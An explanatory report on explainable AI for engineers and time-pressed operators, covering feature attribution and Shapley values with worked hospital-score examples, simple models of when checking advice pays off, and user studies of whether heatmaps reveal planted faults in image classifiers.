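# Explainable AI for engineers and for operators under time pressure

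## What explainable AI is, and how engineers and operators use it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that show a person why an AI system gave an output, or how the system works in general. These methods are needed because people don't write a neural network's rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the data, and reading those numbers doesn't show why the network flagged one X-ray and passed the next. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) adopts a definition of explainability that requires the details or reasons given to make the system's functioning clear to the particular audience receiving them.

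Engineers and operators are two such audiences, and they want very different things. In this report, an engineer is anyone who designs, tests, repairs or investigates an AI system. An operator is anyone who uses the system's output to act in live work, such as an air traffic controller, an emergency physician or a drone supervisor. Whether someone counts as an engineer or an operator depends on the task they are doing. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, warn against sorting people by professional title, since people with different titles can have the same goal and one person may hold several roles.

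### Where the name comes from

*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits the term "explainable AI" (XAI) to the makers of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature often calls the game the first known XAI system, but it was only the first to go by that name. The original paper, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), cites older explanation systems, including Mycin, a 1976 medical program whose developers added explanations because doctors would not accept its diagnoses without them.

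In Full Spectrum Command, the player was a captain commanding about 120 computer-controlled soldiers in urban combat. He wrote a plan, ran the mission for between half an hour and two hours, and then went through an after-action review, the Army's structured look back at an exercise. Explanations appeared only in that review. The software saved thousands of event records to disk during the mission, and afterwards the player could replay the fight, click on any friendly soldier and pick one of five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon had divided itself, how many soldiers it had, and how much ammunition.

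None of the five is a "why" question, a limit that van Lent and colleagues acknowledge. The software stored the instruction that a platoon secures the perimeter before it assaults a building, but not the reason for that sequence, so it could not give a trainee the reason. The developers also removed explanations of smaller units, because they wanted captains to attend to platoons and because the explanations had exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. These were defects of the kind an engineer looks for, but the tool was meant for trainees. In 2004 nobody knew whether the explanations helped trainees. An Army evaluation the year before had covered the game's training value but had not tested the explanations.

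Core and colleagues explicitly described how engineers can use explanations. Suppose a simulated rifleman fails to check his rules of engagement before he fires. A tester who can only watch must repeat the simulation until the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it, but one who can question him can learn from a single shot whether the check was part of his reasoning. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later used the review format in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, as a procedure for people who have to assess an AI agent.

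### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output of a model. For example, a hypothetical hospital model might read a patient's record and raise an alert when it predicts that the patient will get worse. For each alert, the attribution would give one score to the patient's breathing rate, another to their age, and so on. LIME, a widely used method, gets these scores by running the model on many altered copies of the case and fitting a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For images, it makes the copies by replacing patches with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

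A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. If the heatmap highlights the hospital's printed mark on an X-ray rather than the lung, an engineer has reason to suspect that the model is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to it.

Other kinds of explanation don't use scores. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the breathing rate had been 20, there would have been no alert". An explanation by example shows a past patient whom the model treats as similar to this one, along with what happened to him. A rule states a condition under which the model gives the output, such as "over 75 and breathing faster than 25 a minute". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100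 articles, lists the questions that explanations can answer, including why, why not, what if and how to. An attribution addresses "why", but someone who wants to know what would have prevented the alert needs a counterfactual.

A natural-language rationale gives the reasons in sentences. Full Spectrum Command filled fixed templates from its log, so its sentences could hardly differ from what the log recorded. A language model that writes its own rationale isn't constrained this way. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish plausibility, whether an explanation convinces a human reader, from faithfulness, whether it reflects the process that produced the output. A fluent paragraph can convince a doctor and still be wrong about how the model produced its output. The distinction applies to every kind of explanation, but a lack of faithfulness is especially hard to notice in prose.

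Researchers can also look inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal features and the circuits that connect them. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to name. This work requires full access to the model and time to interpret the results, and Dhar and colleagues assign it to developers.

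### A small attribution by hand

Feature attribution is the kind with the most mathematics behind it, and a model with three features is enough to show how it works. Let the hospital's risk score be

score = −20 + 0.2 × age + 1.5 × breaths per minute + 4 × lactate

where lactate is a blood marker that doctors watch in very sick patients. The numbers are invented. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives the rule for such a model: a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, minus its weight times its average value.

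| | This patient | Average case | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 80 | 60 | 0.2 | +4 |
| Breaths per minute | 28 | 18 | 1.5 | +15 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Score | 42 | 25 | | +17 |

The contributions add up to 17, exactly the difference between this patient's score and the average score. The constant of −20 cancels out. Most of the excess risk comes from fast breathing and a little comes from age, while the lactate lowers the score slightly.

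The same patient can also be compared with a lung ward, where the average patient is 75, takes 26 breaths a minute and has the same average lactate of 1.5. The average score there is 40. Age now contributes 1 point, breathing 3 and lactate −2. Breathing has dropped from 15 points to 3, although the model and the patient are the same. An attribution always depends on the comparison used, so a display that leaves out the comparison gives an incomplete explanation.

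Real models are rarely additive. Suppose the score adds 6 further points when a patient is over 75 and also breathes more than 25 times a minute. Which feature earned the 6? Start from the first table's average case and put in this patient's values one at a time. If age goes in first, the extra points arrive with the breathing rate; if breathing goes in first, they arrive with age. The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, takes the average over all possible orders, so each feature gets 3 of the 6 points. Age now stands at 7, breathing at 18 and lactate at −2, and the total of 23 again matches the gap between the new score of 48 and the average case's 25. For a model with p features the general formula is

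φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people approximate the sum.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the output, an absent feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions. The theorem does not settle which attribution is correct, because someone must first decide what it means for a feature to be absent. For example, one can fill in a missing breathing rate from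 all patients, or only from patients who resemble this one in other respects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

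Even a correct attribution is easy to misread. It describes the model, not the patient. A sedative that slowed this patient's breathing to 18 would lower the original score by 15 points but might kill him. A positive contribution also doesn't mean that a higher value would raise the score. If a model gives blood oxygen a negative weight, low oxygen makes a positive contribution, and raising the patient's oxygen would lower the score.

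### One output or the whole model

The attribution in the table is a local explanation because it concerns one output. The three weights describe how the model treats everybody, so they are a global explanation. A large model has no such short list of weights, so people have to build a global explanation in other ways. For example, the tutorial *Introduction to SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP)* mentions computing local attributions for many cases and combining them.

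Dhar and colleagues match global explanations to developers and auditors, and local ones to operators and the people whom a decision affects. This is sound up to a point, since a nurse at a bedside has little use for the model's average behaviour. But the match is a design proposal, and practice seems to differ. According to Labarta and colleagues, local techniques serve mostly as internal debugging tools. Engineers also seem to start from a single odd case and then move to the model's broader behaviour.

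### What each user needs to decide

| | Engineer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is wrong with the model? | Should I follow this output now? |
| Time available | Usually hours to weeks | Seconds to minutes |
| Cases | Many, chosen and rerun at will | The one that the work brings |
| Expertise | Strong on the technology, often weak on the domain | Strong on the domain, often weak on the technology |
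| Possible action | Change the data, the model or its settings | Accept, reject or delay |
| Cost of error | A wasted search, or a fault that stays in and recurs | Harm in this case, often beyond repair |

The row on expertise follows Dhar and colleagues, who also describe operators as making decisions in real time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes much the same distinction between explainability for development and investigation and explainability for live operation.

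The possible actions matter most in the table. An engineer can treat an explanation as a hint and test it. If the heatmap suggests a shortcut, she can cover the hospital's mark, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. A misleading explanation may waste an afternoon. She can also read two hundred explanations side by side and find a pattern that no single one shows. The physician with one patient and one alert cannot rerun the model on corrected input, or repair the model if the explanation looks wrong. But he knows the patient, which the engineer does not, and an explanation is useful to him to the extent that it lets him use that knowledge. If the alert rests on a breathing rate of 28 and he has just counted 16, he can reject it at once.

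Explanations must also appear quickly. Labarta and colleagues cite human-computer interaction research that finds an interactive system must respond within about a second to avoid breaking the user's train of thought. That figure covers only the computer's delay, and the operator also needs time to read the explanation.

Troubleshooting falls between the engineer's role and the operator's. An alarm might wake an on-call engineer at night because a fraud model has started to block every payment. She can change the system, but she has as little time as an operator. She can restore yesterday's version or switch the model off without knowing the cause, then look for the cause once payments resume. A maintenance engineer with an aircraft at the gate might have half an hour to decide whether to replace a valve that his diagnostic system has flagged as faulty. During that time he is an operator,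 despite his job title, because he acts on the system's output and cannot alter the system. Both work under time pressure, which means they have less time to decide than they would choose to take.

### Following right and wrong advice

An operator's choice to follow or reject has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system's advice was right.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
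|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. A single accuracy figure can hide an explanation's effect on each. If a system gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 900, operators who follow 80% of both the right and the wrong advice decide correctly in 740 cases. They follow right advice in 720 of these and reject wrong advice in 20. If an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, so that they follow 90% of both, correct decisions rise to 820. But overreliance also grows, from 80 cases to 90, and the operators are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanation would not improve accuracy,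 because operators would be correct in 500 cases with or without it.

The table has no cell for delay. While a controller spends ten seconds reading why the system proposes a turn, the aircraft keep moving, and the controller has neither followed nor rejected the advice.

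## Theory: when an explanation repays the time it takes

Reading an explanation takes an operator time. It may help the operator catch wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject correct advice. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate of whether reading it is worthwhile.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that the advice is right and h the operator's accuracy when he decides alone. If he checks the advice, d is the chance that he catches it when it is wrong, and f is the chance that he rejects it when it is right. An operator who follows everything is correct with probability p. Checking helps him when the advice is wrong, he catches it and his own answer is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)dh. It hurts him when the advice is right, he rejects it and his own answer is wrong, which happens with probability pf(1 − h). So

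gain = (1 − p)dh − pf(1 − h)

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and an operator working alone is right 70% of the time. Given enough time, he catches half of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice. In 1,000 cases, the system is wrong 100 times. He catches 50 of these errors and gets 35 of those cases right. In the other 900 cases, he rejects right advice 45 times and gets 13.5 of those cases wrong. The net gain is 21.5 correct decisions per 1,000, or 2.15 percentage points.

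Suppose time pressure makes him catch only a fifth of the wrong advice (d = 0.2) and nothing else changes. He then corrects 14 errors and still introduces 13.5, so the gain is 0.05 percentage points, or one decision in 2,000. His catch rate fell by 60% but the gain fell by almost 98%, because he still wrongly rejects as much right advice as before. With these figures, he has to catch about 19% of the wrong advice to break even, and more if the system's errors are rarer. These numbers and the later ones that build on them are illustrative, but the gain falls by a larger proportion than the catch rate whatever the exact figures. The measured effects of time limits come from online experiments.

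The formula may overstate the gain because it uses the same h for every case, and a case the system gets wrong may well be hard for the operator too. It also assumes that the operator works the case out afresh after rejecting the advice. If the choice is yes or no and rejecting one answer means taking the other, the gain becomes (1 − p)d − pf, which is 0.5 points for the unhurried operator and a loss of 2.5 points for the rushed one.

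All of this benefit comes from checking, which an operator can also do without an explanation. In some jobs, an explanation's only benefit is that it makes checking faster. Suppose the physician could catch the same half of the errors by reading the patient's chart for a minute. An explanation that lets her catch them in 20 seconds saves 40 seconds but doesn't improve her accuracy.

### The cost of delay

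Let each second of delay do harm worth c, measured in correct decisions, and let the check take t seconds. The net gain is then

net gain = (1 − p)dh − pf(1 − h) − ct

Suppose the check takes 20 seconds, which may be ample for a simple alert but rushed for a complicated one. If the operator loses 0.05 points for each second of delay, he loses 1 point in total. Compared with following the advice unchecked, the unhurried operator still ends up 1.15 points ahead, while the rushed one ends up 0.95 points behind. Checking becomes a net loss once t exceeds the gain (before subtracting the delay) divided by c, which is 43 seconds for the unhurried operator and 1 second for the rushed one.

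The harm from a delay doesn't always grow steadily. For an air traffic controller, a delay may do no harm until the aircraft are too close together, and then it may be catastrophic. In that case, the chance of missing the deadline is what matters. The unhurried operator is correct in 92.15% of cases, against 90% if he follows every recommendation. He would lose that advantage if about 2.3% of his checks ran past the point where any decision was useful.

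### One repair or 100,000 checks

An engineer has to spend time on explanations only once to remove a fault. Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases and one fault makes it wrong in 1% of them. The engineer spends 40 hours studying explanations of the model's outputs, finds the fault and removes it. The operators spend 20 seconds on the explanation in every case.

| | Hours spent | Errors avoided | Errors avoided per hour |
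|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer removes the fault | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Operators check, unhurried | 556 | 2,150 | 3.9 |
| Operators check, rushed | 556 | 50 | 0.09 |

Operators who have time avoid more errors in total than the engineer does, because they can catch mistakes of any origin and she has removed only one cause. But she avoids far more errors per hour spent. The table assumes that her search for a fault succeeds, which searches often don't, but she would still avoid more errors per hour if only one search in six succeeded. The number of cases matters more. Below about 15,500 cases, unhurried operators avoid more errors per hour than she does, so a hospital with a few hundred alerts a year can't count on her advantage. Rushed operators do much worse than she does, spending 11 hours reading explanations for each error they avoid.

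### When advice is cheap to check

An explanation can improve the operators' figures by raising d, lowering f or shortening t. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Their example is a maze. If the system only reports that a way through exists, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution may take a very long time to find but is quick to check. With perfect checking (d = 1 and f = 0), the gain in the running example would be 7 points.

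Even when an explanation shows whether the AI is right, operators need a good answer of their own for when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, rises to 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, rises to 55%. They can't do better because 90% of the time they learn only that the AI is wrong.

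In most of the tasks on which researchers test explanations, the explanation doesn't let people check the answer, as it can in a maze. A list of feature weights doesn't show whether a defendant will reoffend. A system might wrongly call a film review positive and highlight believable evidence, such as praise for the special effects, when the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A system reading a lung scan might highlight an artefact outside the lung. That should worry the doctor, but the diagnosis could still be correct, and she now has less time to work it out from scratch. Fok and Weld's claim covers decisions but not debugging, where the same highlight would be a useful lead.

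Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, this either didn't happen or happened just as well without explanations. The perfect match calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already published. A stronger test would have other people rate the explanations before anyone saw how the participants did.

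One of the five successes is the maze work of Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats overreliance as a choice. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth it. The paper tests this in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

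In small mazes, people who saw the highlighted path followed wrong advice as often as people who saw only the suggested exit. In the largest mazes, the highlighted path reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, and that the effect would depend on how much a person enjoys hard thinking, but they found neither. When the path was written out in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlight, and about as much as with no explanation. When the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

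These results fit the cost-benefit account, but most of them also fit a simpler one. Perhaps people can't solve a large maze, and the highlight lets them catch an error they would otherwise miss, without any weighing of costs and benefits. The fourth study separates the two explanations better. Participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they overrelied less when the reward was higher, although the mazes were equally hard and the highlights equally clear. So at least part of the overreliance was a choice. In the last study, participants would give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, which suggests that they noticed the difference in effort and valued it.

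It is uncertain how much of this applies to a control room. None of the five studies varied the time available, though the account implies that a deadline should have the same effect as the written directions, by making the check not worth the effort. The stakes were also tiny, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold when a mistake is serious. If I were an operator, I would doubt the results mainly because the explanations were ideal. Every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong, which no feature attribution offers.

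 This matters more than the stakes, because a hospital can raise an operator's attention but can't make an attribution into a proof.

If people choose when to check, following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. Overreliance is usually defined by the outcome, but Fok and Weld object that nobody knows the outcome when deciding. Someone who is right 60% of the time, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, should follow the AI even in the cases where it is wrong. They prefer to judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever is expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI. By that standard, the rushed operator, who loses 0.95 points by checking, is right to follow the advice unread. By the usual definition, he overrelies every time the system is wrong, so he will look careless in a study that counts only overreliance.

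### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every signal relates to the true state of the world and never tires or runs out of time. They define the value of a signal V by the best expected result that such an agent can reach after seeing it:

R(V) = E[ max over actions a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

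Here s is the true state, for example whether the patient has the disease, and u(a, s) is how good action a is in that state. Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. They prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation is worth nothing to the ideal agent. A computer calculates it from the features and the prediction, so it can't add any information about the patient to what they already contain. Someone who knew the hospital model's weights and averages could work out without the explanation that fast breathing added 15 points to the risk score.

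Real operators can't do this in the time they have, so an explanation can help them. The theorem implies that its whole benefit to them is the time and effort it saves, and Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar claim on other grounds.

Guo and colleagues also show how to estimate, before running a study, how much an explanation could improve people's decisions. The researcher first records decisions made without explanations, then works out how much better an ideal agent would do with the features than with those decisions alone. When they reanalysed an older experiment on fake hotel reviews, they found that explanations could help a lot, because people were bad at spotting fakes. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, but random heatmaps raised it by 7, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with what the heatmaps showed. In a second experiment, on whether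 reviews of books and beer were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, because they contained almost nothing useful that readers didn't already know.

On this basis they reject the claim that an explanation must allow verification. A warning that the model is often unreliable doesn't verify anything about a particular patient, but it may send the doctor back to her own observations, and she may do better as a result. They seem to be right in principle. The point also matters in practice, since a short warning takes a second to read and an attribution with twelve scores takes longer. Verification is more dependable, though, because a doctor who can check the answer doesn't have to guess when the warning applies.

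The theorem is less applicable to engineers because its proof treats the model as fixed and known, whereas an engineer is usually trying to find out what the model does. Two models can give the same verdict on the same comment for different internal reasons, and even an ideal agent can use an explanation that exposes those reasons to work out which model she has. Guo and colleagues include a task of this kind, in which the auditor must decide whether a model's training data contained toxic comments. The three most important features from a sparse autoencoder held almost all the useful information. But even with five features, accuracy rose by only 4 points, and a language model stood in for the human auditors, so this is weak evidence about what engineers would do.

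### Experts, and the timing of explanations

Experienced people often don't decide in the way assumed so far, by reading the advice, checking it and then, if necessary, working out an answer. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions, an expert recognises a situation as one of a familiar kind, and a workable action comes to mind with it. The expert tests that action and looks for another only if it seems likely to fail. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, draws on Klein to argue that designers shouldn't treat intuition as a fault to correct. He cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than deliberate hypothesis testing.

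If this is right, the expert weighs an explanation against his own judgement, which took a few seconds and is often good. A clinician at the bedside might recognise a single cue, such as a breathing rate that he can see is wrong, but not a column of attribution scores. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, proposes that designers choose the form of an explanation to suit the expert's way of deciding, the risk and the time available.

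Another option is to give the explanation before or after the decision instead of during it. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, treats situation awareness as critical to overseeing an AI system. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In a webinar with almost the same title, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainable AI as ways of supporting it. Transparency means that a display continuously shows what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, so it covers the present and the near future. Explainable AI mostly covers what the system has already done, and helps the operator build a mental model of how the system works.

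The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise expects operators under time pressure to decide mainly from the live display, with explanations mostly improving their understanding for next time. For example, a controller would see which aircraft the system is tracking and what turn it plans, then review the reasons for the turn after the shift.

If an hour's briefing raises the rushed operator's chance of catching wrong advice from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7 more correct decisions in every 1,000 cases, with no added delay in any of them. But a briefing goes out of date. According to the National Academies committee, some researchers expect systems that keep learning to change faster than people can update their mental models, and therefore want more information on the live display. Others think operators in demanding military work will be too overloaded to use that information,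 and would put it into training and debriefing. Which approach is better probably depends on how often the system changes, and the committee leaves the question to further research.

The boundary between the two is also less clear in practice than in their definitions. The line "breathing rate 28, rising" beside an alert is both part of a live display and an explanation. Its length probably matters more to an operator than which of the two it is called.

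### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller would have the system show evidence for and against the possibilities that the person wants to consider, rather than recommend an answer and justify it. His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system narrows them to three, and the doctor, who makes the diagnosis, picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against.

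Miller hopes that people won't fixate on a recommendation if they don't get one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better than those who fixated. The study gives some support for showing people contrary evidence, but it concerns how people reason, not how they use a machine. Miller's paper describes a framework and a prototype screen but includes no experiment showing that they improve decisions.

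Miller's proposal would take the doctor a minute if she spent 20 seconds on each of the three diagnoses. If she loses 0.05 points for each second of delay, as before, that minute takes away 3 points. She also gives up the option of simply following the system. If the system is right 90% of the time, the evidence would have to raise her own accuracy from 70% to more than 93% for the change to be worthwhile. If the system were right only 60% of the time, she would need just over 63%, which she already exceeds without the evidence. Miller's proposal therefore looks best where the expert is about as accurate as the system or better, and worst where a strong system advises a less accurate operator in a hurry.

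A shorter version might suit experts under pressure. The operator names the answer they already have in mind, and the system shows the strongest evidence against it. That could take 20 seconds or less and would match how Klein's experts work.

Miller doesn't expect his approach to reduce mental effort, although he thinks filtering out unlikely options could speed up some urgent decisions. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. An engineer looking for a shortcut that a model has learned fits that description better than most operators do.

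## Tests with planted faults: whether explanations reveal defects in a model

The theory favours engineers, but only if explanations lead them to faults. Nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary model, so researchers can't tell how many an explanation method misses. They get around this by planting a fault. For example, they might train a model on X-rays where every image of a child below the age of puberty carries a hospital's mark, and confirm that the model relies on the mark. They then show explanations of the model's outputs to people who don't know about the mark, or to a program that stands in for such people, and score whether the people or program find the fault or at least reject the model.

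A good test compares the faulty model with a sound one, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of every model would otherwise get a perfect score. It also compares people who see explanations with a group that sees none, because people can often tell from the outputs alone that something is wrong.

### Faults in the data, the weights and the inputs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model receives in use. They planted examples of each in image classifiers and ran more than a dozen attribution methods on them. Several of these start from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank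 image to the real one.

The researchers planted a shortcut by putting every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting model sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then compared each method's heatmap with an ideal one that put all the weight on the background, using an index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated noise scores almost 0. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient reference built from the model's own heatmap of the empty background. An engineer looking at these heatmaps would have had a fair chance of noticing the shortcut.

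Wrong labels were much harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one from a model trained on the right label. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the model, looked more promising. In an exploratory test with 50 mislabelled images, an engineer working down the ranking would have had to check 11% of the training set on average.

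To plant a fault in the weights, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. A heatmap that describes the model should then change. But with guided backpropagation and several related methods, the heatmaps stayed almost the same even after the upper layers were randomised. These methods pass relevance backwards through the network and keep only the positive contributions at each step. An engineer using one could get a convincing outline of a bird from a network that no longer recognised birds. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP did better on this test.

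The last fault was an input of the wrong kind, such as a picture of clothing given to a model trained on handwritten digits. The plain-gradient heatmap looked fairly similar to the one from a model trained on clothing (similarity index 0.70), but the two pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001). Computing the correlation would have exposed this fault, which a person who only looked at the heatmaps could easily have missed.

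### What people did with the heatmaps

The same paper includes a study of 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether each model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound, one relied on backgrounds, one was trained on scrambled labels, and one had a random top layer. In a fifth condition, the sound model was given breeds that were not in its training data.

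Participants rejected the model with scrambled labels and the one with random weights, and didn't recommend the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases they relied mainly on the predictions, where an error such as a pug labelled as a Chihuahua can be seen without a heatmap. The shortcut model was a better test of the explanations, because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures and participants could have learned little about the fault from its predictions.

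| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty model far lower than the sound one with two of the three methods, but slightly higher with integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models with attributions, which seems a little too strong for the other two methods. Most participants reported that the heatmap hadn't highlighted the area they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The study also had no group without heatmaps. Each breed had its own background, so a participant who saw every beagle in a canyon might have become suspicious from the photographs alone.

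### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All the heatmaps of the shortcut model came from pictures that contained the shortcut. An engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital's mark may never look at an X-ray that has one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They planted a signal in the pictures, which was a hospital's mark, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a picture switched the prediction to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

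When the hospital's mark was in the picture, the heatmaps usually showed it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal heatmap was between 0.65 and 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On X-rays without the mark, the engineer has to notice something odd in a heatmap of an ordinary hand. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps from faulty and sound models and concluded that they don't reveal the shortcut. The heatmaps did differ, since for three of the four methods the similarity was below 0.4, which the study's scale counts as weak. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of her model to compare with, and a different heatmap of a hand gives her no reason to look for a hospital's mark. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation.

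The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When a model without the planted fault received an X-ray with the mark, every attribution method gave the mark some weight, although the model didn't use it. So a highlighted mark doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

In the accompanying study, 200 people rated models on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Apart from a control group, participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or the output of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

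| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection, and the influential images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. A warning without an explanation didn't help. The results suggest that explanations help people confirm a suspicion more than they help them form one. Forming one may require someone who knows the domain, such as a radiographer who remembers that the children's ward stamps its films.

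### Choosing a model and predicting its behaviour

Engineers also have to choose between models and predict how a model will behave when conditions change. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave both tasks to people with machine-learning experience. In the first, one model had learned to detect buses and trains, while the other, trained on mislabelled pictures, detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a particular picture and three about which one to deploy at a station. In the second, they saw a picture with a large blurred patch and had to say whether the blur would change the model's prediction.

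Some participants saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad or with GradCAM, another common method. Others saw idealised heatmaps that Im and colleagues had drawn by simple rules, so that most pictures with the same answer had the same pattern of highlights. Some participants saw heatmaps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the questions.

| Heatmap | When participants saw it | Correct, choosing a model | Correct, predicting the effect of blur |
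|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Idealised | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Idealised | Examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

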